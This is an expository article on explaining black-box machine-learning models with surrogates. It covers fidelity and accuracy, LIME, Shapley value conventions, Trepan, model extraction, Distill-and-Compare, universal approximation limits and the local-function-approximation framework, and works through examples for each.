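# Explaining a black box by imitating it: when a copy of a model's behaviour is also an explanation of the model

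## Black boxes, surrogates and the ways of explaining one model through another

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs, such as a loan application into a decision or a photograph into a label. Many such models are black boxes. Anyone with access can choose an input and see the output, but they can't follow the steps in between, either because the owner keeps them secret or because they consist of millions of numbers, too many for a person to follow. Mathematically, a black box is a function f that is known only through its values f(x) for the inputs x that have been tried.

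A common way to explain such a model is to build another one, called a surrogate. We query f on a set of inputs and train a second model g on those inputs, using f's answers in place of the true ones. This requires only inputs and outputs, so it works the same way on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a competitor's product. Methods with this property are called "model-agnostic". The idea is fairly old. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented Trepan, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and uses the answers to grow a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests.

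### Three uses of a surrogate

Trepan's tree is meant for people to read, so g is itself the explanation. This makes g an interpretable surrogate, and it has to stay small. A tree with ten thousand branches might copy the network better but be too large for people to understand.

When a detailed simulation of a physical system is too slow to run thousands of times, engineers often fit a fast emulator, g, to a limited number of runs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) surveys the practice of applying explanation tools to this emulator, which is usually as opaque as the simulator. Here g is a proxy model, and people read the output of the explanation tools rather than g itself. Machine learning analysts do the same when they have a model's predictions but no access to the model. Packt's *Global surrogates* distinguishes this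 use from that of readable surrogates.

The emulator g can also replace f, for instance inside an optimisation loop that tries out many designs. Once g makes the decisions, an explanation of g explains the model in use, and how well it describes f no longer matters much to the people affected by those decisions.

All three are called "surrogates", and one fitted model may well serve in more than one role, so people confuse them. But their risks differ. An interpretable surrogate can mislead about f wherever g departs from f. A proxy model adds another source of error, because the explanation may also misdescribe g.

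### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity measures how closely g reproduces f on a stated set of inputs. Where the outputs are labels, it is the share of matches:

fidelity = (number of inputs with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

Where the outputs are numbers, the usual measure is R-squared, with f's outputs as the target and m as their mean:

R² = 1 − Σ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − m)²

A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means that g does no better than always answering m. Neither formula uses the true answers, unlike accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which a model's label matches what actually happened.

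An example with five invented loan applicants shows how much the two can differ. The model f predicts who will repay, and g and h are candidate surrogates. The numbers in brackets are scores, and a score above 0.5 means "yes".

| Applicant | Repaid in fact | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes (0.9) | yes (0.8) | yes |
| 2 | yes | no (0.4) | no (0.4) | yes |
| 3 | no | yes (0.7) | yes (0.6) | no |
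| 4 | no | no (0.2) | yes (0.6) | no |
| 5 | yes | no (0.3) | no (0.3) | yes |

The surrogate g agrees with f on four of the five applicants, a fidelity of 80%, but is right about only one of the five, an accuracy of 20%. The surrogate h has 100% accuracy and 40% fidelity. A bank looking for a better model would do best with h, but g is the better guide to how f treats applicants, because h departs from f wherever f is wrong. Training a surrogate for either fidelity or accuracy may therefore mean giving up some of the other. The gap between the two can never exceed f's error rate, which is 60% here, so they almost coincide when the black box is nearly always right.

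The choice of fidelity measure also matters. On the scores, g's R-squared against f is only about 0.47, because its single miss, on applicant 4, is large. Both measures are averages, so a good overall figure can hide a group of cases on which g and f disagree.

### LIME, a surrogate for one prediction

A small tree can rarely imitate a complicated model on every input, but it has a better chance on inputs close to a single case. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is based on this idea. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method and tried it on models including a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism".

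LIME first represents the post as a row of ones, one for each distinct word. The classifier may use very different features internally, but the explanation has to use pieces that a person recognises. For photographs, these are "super-pixels", patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then perturbs the post by changing random sets of ones to zeros, which produces many copies with words missing. It sends each copy z to the classifier f and records the probability of "Atheism".

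Copies that have lost only a few words count for more than copies that have lost most of them. Each gets the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original post, D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls away. The program now fits a linear formula g to the copies. Writing z′ for the row of ones and zeros that describes a copy, it looks for the g that minimises

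Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

while using no more than K words. A regression technique called the Lasso, which pushes weak coefficients to zero, selects the words, and least squares then sets their coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation. A large positive one means that, among copies close to this post, the presence of the word went with a higher probability of "Atheism".

The newsgroup classifier scored 94% on posts held back from training, but the words the surrogate identified included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", none of which has anything to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheist class. This example supports the method, because a simple count in the training data explained the surrogate's result.

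Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, which is agreement in the vicinity of the case, and a feature that matters there may matter little to the model overall. They also name two ways the procedure can fail. First, the pieces may be unable to express what determines the model's output. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of present and absent patches will reveal it. Second, f may be so nonlinear around the case that no linear formula fits, although the fit on the perturbed copies gives some warning of this.

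A harder problem is deciding what "vicinity" should mean. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared the neighbourhoods on which several such methods fit their surrogates. They report that LIME, on numerical data, samples a cloud of points centred on the case. GSLS, another method, finds the nearest input that f would classify differently and samples around that point instead. A rejected applicant asking what separates them from successful ones may need a different sample from a regulator looking for discrimination, even when the model is the same. The surrogate's meaning depends on this choice, yet few descriptions of the methods state which need the choice serves.

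### Shapley values

LIME's coefficients also depend on settings such as σ and K, which users mostly pick by rule of thumb. Shapley values start from a principle for sharing out credit. They come from cooperative game theory, where d players earn a joint payoff and v(S) is what a group S would earn alone. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

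with the sum running over every group S that leaves i out. The right-hand bracket is what i adds on joining S. The left-hand one is the share of all possible orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the player's average contribution when everyone joins in random order.

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the players and define v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are known. Suppose a credit score is f = 10a + 20b + 30ab, where a is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, b is 1 if the applicant has savings, and each is otherwise 0. An applicant who has both gets a score of 60. If an unknown feature counts as 0, then v(∅) = 0, v({a}) = 10, v({b}) = 20 and v({a, b}) = 60. If income is added first, it contributes 10 and savings then contribute 50. If savings are added first, they contribute 20 and income then contributes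 40. Averaging over the two orders gives 25 for income and 35 for savings, which sum to 60.

A set of Shapley values is a small surrogate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this explicit by treating an explanation as a linear formula with one term for each feature, present or absent. They showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the terms add up to f's output for the case, a missing feature has a value of zero, and a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination. They called the result SHAP. They also found that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it has no limit on the number of features and if each copy of the case that keeps s of the d features has the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the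 number of ways to choose s features from d. This version is called KernelSHAP.

### Three ways to remove a feature

The worked example assumed that an unknown feature counts as 0. Most models cannot run with a missing input, so each unknown feature needs a value. One option is a fixed baseline, as above. Another is to draw values from the marginal distribution, which means from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. The third is to draw them from the conditional distribution, which means only from cases that share the known features. In both the second and third options, v(S) is the model's average output over the draws.

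Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have both income and savings and the other half have neither. The same model and the same applicant then give:

| Filling for the absent feature | v(∅) | v(income) | v(savings) | v(both) | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Marginal draw | 30 | 35 | 40 | 60 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
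| Conditional draw | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 |

In the marginal row, v(income) averages f over applicants with and without savings, (60 + 10) / 2 = 35, although nobody in the data has an income and no savings. In the conditional row, a steady income implies savings, so v(income) is 60. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that these two conventions agree only when the features are independent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the variety of conventions makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless. That slightly overstates the problem, since the theorem still holds once v is chosen, but it gives no basis for choosing v.

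Each convention has a drawback. Baselines can be arbitrary. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), being male gets a credit of 0 or −10 in equivalent models, depending on whether the data codes men as 0 or 1. Marginal draws can evaluate f on combinations of features that no real person has. Conditional draws can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and the conditional method gave credit to those seven as well. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a protected characteristic affects a decision through its correlates may want this behaviour, while someone debugging the code will not. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the choice in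 its title depend on the application, which seems right.

Conditional draws are also hard to carry out. To take Chen and colleagues' example, hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there is almost nothing to average over. One remedy they favour is to train another surrogate to match f's predictions with features held out, which means that some explanation methods use a copy of the model even when they are explaining the original. Practice is also divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* treats the conditional version as standard, whereas Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, report that the SHAP software uses marginal draws by default.

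A surrogate for the lender's model, g = 60b, uses only savings. It returns f's exact score for every applicant in the data, 60 for those with both features and 0 for those with neither, so its R-squared is 1. With conditional draws, g and f have the same Shapley values, 15 for each feature. With marginal draws, g's values are 0 for income and 30 for savings, while f's are 12.5 and 17.5. Someone who read only the formula for g would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores income.

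## The case for imitating a black box and then explaining the copy

The main reason for explaining a copy is that outsiders often can't examine the original. Companies that sell risk scores tend to keep the formula and the training data secret, as Tan, Caruana and colleagues note in *Distill-and-Compare* (2017). They also often restrict how outsiders can run new cases through the model. Vidal and Ferry, in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), consider after-the-fact explanation most important where it isn't feasible to build a model that people can understand directly. They also warn that such explanations can be unstable and misleading.

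A model-agnostic method is also convenient, because an auditor can use one procedure on every lender's model, compare the results, and keep the same procedure when a lender changes its model's design. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that even procedures written for neural networks can work on any black box, as long as they only query the network.

### The argument

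Let E be a method of explanation, such as Shapley values. The argument for applying E to a copy has five premises:

1. We can query any black box f.
2. A flexible enough model g can approximate f's outputs as closely as we like.
3. We have a method E that explains models of g's kind.
4. E's explanation of a model depends only on the model's outputs for each input, and not on how the model computes them.
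5. If g's outputs differ only slightly from f's, E's explanation of g differs only slightly from its explanation of f.

It follows that E's explanation of g, which we can compute, is close to the explanation E would give of f. If the copy were perfect, premise 4 would be enough, because E would return the same explanation for both models. Real copies contain errors, so the argument also needs premise 5, a continuity condition that some explanation methods satisfy and others don't.

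The argument does not show that E is a good method. If Shapley values explain f poorly, the Shapley values of a perfect copy will explain it just as poorly.

The argument applies less well to interpretable surrogates, because for them E means reading the surrogate, and two trees can look different and still compute the same function. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both income and savings. A tree that tests income first approves the same people as a tree that tests savings first, so a reader can't learn anything about the lender's model from the order of the tests. The reader can transfer only the tree's mapping from inputs to outputs to the lender's model.

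### Trepan: growing a tree from queries

Trepan, Craven and Shavlik's tree-growing algorithm, starts by labelling the training examples with the network's answers. It then adds one test at a time, always at the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured only on those cases. A leaf with 30% of the cases and 90% fidelity scores 0.03, so it comes after a leaf with 10% of the cases and 60% fidelity, which scores 0.04.

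An ordinary decision tree has few training examples left for choosing tests at its deeper nodes. Trepan adds artificial cases by drawing random feature values that satisfy every test on the path to the leaf and querying the network for their labels, until it has at least 1,000 cases. Each test can combine several conditions in the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". Trepan stops splitting a leaf once the samples make it very likely that nearly all inputs there get the same label. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 tests.

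They compared Trepan's trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the true labels:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
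| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees trained to imitate the network were more accurate on all four tasks than the trees trained on the true labels, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, with an average of 10 tests on the protein task, compared with 155 for C4.5.

For explanation, fidelity is the measure that matters. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed about one case in seven. There are only two classes, so either the tree or the network was right in each disagreement, and their accuracies imply that the tree was right about 40% of the time. That makes the tree a respectable classifier, but in every disagreement it gives reasons for an answer that the network did not give. The invented cases are a further weakness, because Trepan draws each feature separately, which creates the same kind of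 unrealistic combinations as marginal draws do for Shapley values.

### Model extraction: sampling where the tree needs data

Bastani, Kim and Bastani reason in *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) that if a tree approximates f well enough, any problem in f should show up in the tree. Their algorithm resembles Trepan but uses a richer model of the data. It models the training inputs as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, which can capture some of the links between features. To split a leaf, it samples new inputs from the mixture, restricted to those that reach that leaf, labels them with f and picks the test that best separates the labels.

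Their longer paper, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), proves that with enough samples the extracted tree will very probably agree on nearly all inputs with the tree that the same procedure would grow from unlimited samples. The theorem covers the error from limited sampling but not the error from the tree's limited size, so a tree with 31 nodes may be a poor copy of f however many samples are used to grow it.

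In practice, sampling error also shrinks slowly as the sample grows. On a model of diabetes risk, pairs of trees from separate runs had the same test at 52% of matching nodes with 2,000 samples per split, and at 67% with 20,000. Two explanations of the same model therefore still differed at about a third of these nodes. Born-again trees, an earlier method, agreed at only 25% at the larger sample size.

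Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with trees built by CART, a standard algorithm, using only f's answers for the original data. Their trees had higher fidelity on all 12 problems. For the six classification problems, they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. Their trees scored between 0.842 and 0.997, and CART's scored between 0.818 and 0.967. Some gains were small. For copies of a random forest on breast cancer data, the scores were 0.957 and 0.945.

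The diabetes model shows what a tree can reveal. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree gave a low risk to those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical link but suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might already have acted to reduce their risk. The same pattern appeared in the patient data and in the forest itself, and this direct check on the forest supports the finding better than any fidelity score could. An ordinary ranking of features would have missed the pattern, because none of the diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features.

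A feature's absence from the tree is weaker evidence. In the shorter paper, Bastani and colleagues trained ten forests to predict students' grades, and gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees. In those seven cases, the forest's average predictions for male and female students differed by a mean of 0.49 points out of 20. In the other three, the mean difference was still 0.25 points.

### Distill-and-Compare: working without new queries

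Trepan and model extraction both choose inputs and send them to the black box. Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for auditors who can't query the black box. They have only a table of past cases, with some or all of the features, the score each case received and what happened afterwards. Premise 1 then holds only weakly, since the auditors can look up f's answers for those cases but can't get its answers for new ones.

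The procedure begins with the scale of the scores. If they don't rise in line with the actual risk, the auditors transform them until they do. Next they train a "mimic model" to predict the scores and an "outcome model" to predict what happened. Both have the form

h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each hᵢ is a curve that anyone can plot for one feature, and each hᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds. Because both models are sums of the same kind, the auditors can subtract one curve from the other. A positive difference at age 30, say, means that the mimic model assigns more risk at that age than the outcomes support. Repeated training on different parts of the data gives a confidence interval for each difference, which helps to separate real differences from noise.

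Tan and colleagues checked the method on two scores they had independent information about. The first was a formula for the risk that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 scored records with 40 features, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features 0. The second was a Chicago police score for involvement in shootings. The department released 16 features and said that the score used eight of them, and the mimic model gave importance only to those eight. The results are encouraging, although the New York formula is easy to recover because it is a simple sum.

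Fidelity was lower on the commercial scores. Without the pairwise terms, the root-mean-square error was 2.6 on Lending Club's loan ratings, which run from 2 to 36, and 2.0 on COMPAS, a proprietary and much-disputed score for the risk of reoffending, which runs from 1 to 10. A random forest, which is more flexible, had the same error on COMPAS, and adding 3,000 people to the training set reduced the error only to 1.98.

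The likely cause is missing information. If f uses a feature that predicts the outcome but is missing from the table, the mimic and outcome models should both tend to go wrong on the same cases. Tan and colleagues found that the two models' errors had a correlation of between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, and little or none for the other scores. Missing features limit premise 2 in practice, because a more flexible g can't make up for inputs that the auditors never see.

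### A neural network as universal interpreter

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Explain Neural Networks*, take the argument furthest. They want an explanation that, unlike LIME's, holds over the whole input space. They attribute the failure of earlier surrogates to readable models performing worse than complicated ones, so they use a type of neural network that they consider explainable as the copy.

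They define an interpretation of f as an explainable model E_f with

|f(x) − E_f(x)| < δ for every x in the input space

where δ is a chosen error. A model counts as explainable if we can know the global effect of each of its parameters on the output. Linear formulas pass this test, and Dong and colleagues argue that formulas made of linear pieces do too.

A fully connected network can be such a formula. Each of its units takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. Under the common ReLU rule, the unit passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on 0 otherwise. A network with one input and two such units might be

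g(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 3)

When x is below 1, both units are off and g is 0. Between 1 and 3, only the first is on and g is 2x − 2. Above 3, both are on and g is 4. In larger networks too, each pattern of active units defines a region of inputs where the network is exactly a linear formula, whose coefficients follow from the weights.

For networks with smooth units, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, Dong and colleagues first replace the curve with straight segments. They start with the lines the curve approaches at its ends and add a tangent wherever the fit is worst. Each layer can magnify an error by at most a fixed factor, so the error of the whole network shrinks to zero as the number of segments grows. They tested this on FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images in ten classes. A sigmoid network had an accuracy of 88.44%, and its replacements had 86.73% with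 two segments, 88.13% with three and 88.51% with five. These accuracies are close, but they don't measure how often a replacement gives the same label as the original.

Dong and colleagues can explain fully connected networks in this sense, so they propose using them to interpret every other black box. They train a ReLU network to reproduce the black box's outputs, which is called "distillation", and then use the network's linear pieces as the explanation. They tested this on LeNet, a small image classifier that is not fully connected because it scans images with filters. The copy had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and it gave the same label as LeNet on 92.82% of the FashionMNIST test images.

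They also compared the method with LIME on 2,000 of these images. Their copy agreed with LeNet on 93.45%, while labels from LIME's surrogates agreed on 9.75%, about what random guessing would achieve with ten classes. LIME fits each surrogate to account for one prediction, not to classify images, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method explains better.

The main result also falls short of Dong and colleagues' own definition, which requires the copy to be close to the original model on every input. The copy disagreed with LeNet on 7% of the images and was slightly more accurate (89.80% against 89.16%), so it must have corrected some of LeNet's mistakes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and call the method "only a preliminary scheme". They did not test whether the linear pieces describe LeNet correctly, which leaves premises 4 and 5 unexamined.

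It's also doubtful that anyone could read the explanation. With 320 hidden units, there are up to 2³²⁰ patterns, far too many to list, so Dong and colleagues compute the formula only for inputs that someone asks about. The formula for a single image has 784 coefficients per class. For problems with two classes, they also built a more compact version, a single layer with one unit for each piece of the boundary. Five units were enough to match a network that told T-shirts from trousers with 99.80% accuracy, but they concede that this version scales less well.

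Dong and colleagues support premise 4. They distinguish a model's outward behaviour from its inner mechanism, and suspect that a ReLU network has no inner mechanism to describe because it is just a piecewise linear function. If they are right, an explanation that covers only the behaviour of such a network leaves nothing out.

Their support for premise 5 is less secure. They argue that once δ is small enough, the copy must give the same labels as the original. This is correct for a single input, because if the original's top score leads by more than 2δ, errors smaller than δ can't reverse the order. But the lead shrinks to zero at the boundary between two classes, so no single δ works for every input.

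### What universal approximation guarantees

Premise 2 has a famous theorem behind it. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer:

G(x) = Σ αⱼ σ(yⱼ · x + θⱼ)

Here σ is any continuous function that goes from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, and the other symbols are adjustable weights. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1, and any error ε above zero, some G of this form stays within ε of f everywhere on the cube. The theorem also covers ReLU networks, because max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) is one such σ.

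The guarantee applies only to the cube, or to some other bounded region after rescaling, and two models that agree there may differ completely outside it. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of units or the size of the weights. For classifiers, whose output jumps from one label to another, Cybenko proved the weaker result that the region where G goes wrong can be made as small as we like. The theorem doesn't fix where that region lies, so it could still contain many of the cases that an auditor cares about.

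More importantly, the theorem establishes that a good G exists without giving a way to find it. The proof is by contradiction and assumes that we know f everywhere. Someone with a black box knows f only at the points they have queried, and many functions match f at those points but differ elsewhere. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, showed that algorithms given only f's values at such points cannot in general approach f as fast as approximation theory would allow.

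Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, calculated how many queries a guarantee would take. Suppose that f is a ReLU network with d inputs and L layers of at most 3d units each, and that no weight is larger than c. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 on every input, whichever network of this kind f happens to be, the number of queries m must satisfy

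m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L − 2))

With 15 inputs, 7 layers and c = 2, that comes to about 10¹⁶⁰. The bound holds even if each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so it also applies to the targeted sampling used in Trepan and model extraction.

Achieving a small average error takes far fewer queries, since the number grows only polynomially with d, but it is a much weaker guarantee than a small error everywhere. When Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 values of a function with one input, the average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. Descriptions of the method don't always distinguish between these guarantees. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) requires an approximation to capture the model's behaviour in all parts of the input space, but suggests measuring this by the share of matching labels in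 the data.

The bound describes the worst case, and real models may be much easier to copy. Knowing something about f's form can also greatly reduce the number of queries needed. For example, if f is a polynomial in one variable with degree below m, m queries determine it exactly. But people outside the company that owns a closed model usually have no such knowledge.

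## The view that an explanation is an approximation with a stated scope

Outsiders usually can't guarantee that a copy stays close to a black box on every input. On a more modest view, which doesn't require such closeness, approximating a model can also be a way of explaining it, but only if the explainer states which inputs the copy covers and which question it answers.

Suppose we want to explain the output of f(x) = x² at x = 1 with a straight line. If we sample inputs evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the best-fitting line is about 2x − 0.92. Within that range it is never off by more than 0.17, and its slope of 2 correctly describes how the output responds to small changes in x around 1. At x = −1, the line gives −2.92 where f gives 1, and it rises with x where f falls. The line explains f well near 1, but the explanation is false if it omits that scope.

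The explanation can also depend on the size of the region. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to separate two half-moons of points, then fitted linear surrogates to it on circles of different sizes around one case. The first feature had a positive coefficient on the largest circle and a negative one on the smaller circles, where fidelity was higher. They call the size of the region "coverage" and treat it as a third property of a surrogate, alongside fidelity and complexity. The surrogates for smaller regions fit better but apply to fewer cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates over a range of sizes instead of trusting one, which would at least show the reader where a coefficient changes sign.

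### Eight methods in one formula

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put this position into mathematical form. They define local function approximation as the choice of

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z

Here x₀ is the case and G is a class of readable models, such as linear formulas. The random perturbation ξ changes the case, and its distribution Z sets the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures the gap between f and g on the perturbed case, and E averages it over draws of ξ. The definition requires this average to be zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood.

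Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods fit this formula with a linear g. Four of them (LIME, C-LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion) need only queries to the model. The other four use the model's gradient, which is the slope of its output in each feature. The loss functions of these four compare the slopes of f and g instead of their values. The last column of the table shows each method applied to x² at x = 3.

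| Method | How it changes the case | Loss compares | Result for x² at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | Adds random noise that shrinks towards zero | Slopes | 6 |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes | 6 |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Values | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes | 9 |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the whole input by a factor very close to 1 | Slopes | 18 |
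| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to 0 | Values | 9 |
| LIME | Sets random features to 0, favouring copies close to the case | Values | 9 |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to 0, with Shapley weights | Values | 9 |

All three results are correct. Near 3, the output rises 6 times as fast as x. If x dropped to 0, the output would fall by 9. If the slope at 3 held all the way to 0, the output would fall by 18. Practitioners who run several methods on one prediction often get conflicting answers. Han and colleagues attribute the conflict to each method approximating f over its own neighbourhood with its own loss.

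SmoothGrad shows how the proofs work. If the surrogate has slopes w, the w with the smallest average squared distance from f's gradients is the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad computes. Given enough samples, C-LIME gives the same answer by fitting f's values instead of its gradients. So for this kind of explanation, someone who can query the model but not see its gradients loses only some precision.

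To check the theory, Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics. They explained 100 of its predictions using seven of the methods, once with standard software and once with the matching version of their formula. The two sets of explanations were very similar.

The methods are a little less unified than the table suggests. LIME's formula takes ones and zeros as inputs even when f takes ordinary numbers, and Han and colleagues concede that this is not true function approximation. They also note that, as far as they know, LIME software doesn't hold back any perturbed copies to test the fit, so a surrogate can overfit a small sample and look more faithful than it is. Some methods don't fit the formula at all, including DeepLIFT, which can give different explanations for two networks with identical outputs.

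### The no-free-lunch theorem

Could one explanation of a case be good for every neighbourhood? Han and colleagues prove that it generally can't. Let

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs x of the loss between f and g at x ]

The quantity d(f, G) is the error that the best readable model makes at its worst input. By the theorem, any g* that fits f well on one neighbourhood of x₀ has a largest loss of at least d(f, G) on some other neighbourhood of x₀.

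The new neighbourhood in the proof is the straight segment from x₀ to the input where g* has its largest loss over the whole input space. The largest loss of g* on this segment is therefore its largest loss anywhere, and by definition no member of G can have a largest loss below d(f, G).

Suppose that x runs from −2 to 2 and the loss is the absolute difference. The best line for x² over the whole range is the constant 2, with a largest error of 2, so d is 2. The tangent at x = 1 is 2x − 1. At x = −2 the tangent is −5 and x² is 4, so its largest error on the segment from 1 to −2 is 9.

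This theorem shows that there is no best explanation of a prediction unless a neighbourhood is specified. It doesn't show that an explanation fails anywhere close to the case it explains, because the second neighbourhood may cover the entire input space, as it nearly does here. The theorem also concerns the largest loss, while the methods minimise an average.

A common way to test an explanation is to perturb the features it ranks as least important and measure how much the prediction changes. When Han and colleagues set those features to 0, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. A benchmark can therefore favour a method just because both perturb inputs in the same way, and a ranking of methods means little until we know which perturbation suits the question.

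### Model recovery

The theorem is trivial when f itself belongs to G, because d is then zero. Han and colleagues use this case as a test, which they call model recovery. If the black box is a linear formula and the method explains with linear formulas, the method should return f itself for some setting of the neighbourhood.

A lender might score applicants as 2 × income + 5 × savings, both in thousands. If an applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 4, then C-LIME, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients return the model's weights, 2 and 5. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature, which gives 60 and 20. Han and colleagues found the same split when they applied the methods to a linear model of life expectancy.

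The two answers rank the features in opposite orders, but neither is wrong. Savings count for more per thousand, while income contributed more to this applicant's score. Han and colleagues note that a small change to the loss would make the failing methods return the weights, so this failure is mostly a matter of labelling.

A second, more serious failure occurs when a method misses an effect between the points it queries. Let f(x) = sin(πx) and explain its output at x = 1, which is 0. A method that can only keep x or set it to 0 gets an output of 0 both times and assigns x no effect, although the output reaches 1 at x = 0.5. Changing the loss cannot fix this, because the two queries give no information about the effect. Han and colleagues therefore recommend adding noise for continuous features and switching features off for yes-or-no features. For discrete features with more than two values,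 such as counts, they consider none of the eight methods suitable.

Model recovery is a minimum standard. It shows that a method gets the easy cases right, but people mostly want explanations of models that no readable formula can match.

### How much a local explanation tells its reader

A stated neighbourhood specifies where the approximation was fitted. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what the reader then knows about f. Measuring fidelity can't answer this question, because an "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction f(x₀) is perfectly faithful but gives the reader no new information.

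Suppose the reader knows beforehand that f belongs to some class F, such as decision trees with three levels. The prediction f(x₀) narrows this to the set F_predict, whose members all give that output at x₀. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, whose members would also receive the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

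where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class can fit pure noise:

R(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

The xᵢ are n random inputs, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the functions consistent with the explanation can still match random labels as well as the original set could, the reader has learned nothing usable about f's other outputs. This can happen even when the explanation rules out a few functions. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is 0 almost everywhere, so reporting the gradient at x₀ excludes only the trees with a boundary exactly at x₀.

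Their main results depend on what the reader already knows:

| Explanation | Uninformative if f could be | Informative if f must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function with limited slope and limited curvature |
| Shapley values with marginal draws | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with at most K levels |
| Anchor (a rule under which most cases get the same label) | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with at most K levels |
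| Counterfactual (a nearby input with a different label) | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree with at most K levels |

The parabola shows why. Suppose a reader learns that f(1) = 1 and that the slope there is 2. If f must be a straight line, it must be 2x − 1. If f can be any differentiable function, it can still fit random labels at other points. To construct such a function, take one that passes through (1, 1) and fits the labels, then bend it very close to x = 1 so that its slope there is 2. The bend can be narrow enough to miss all the other points, so the function still fits the labels.

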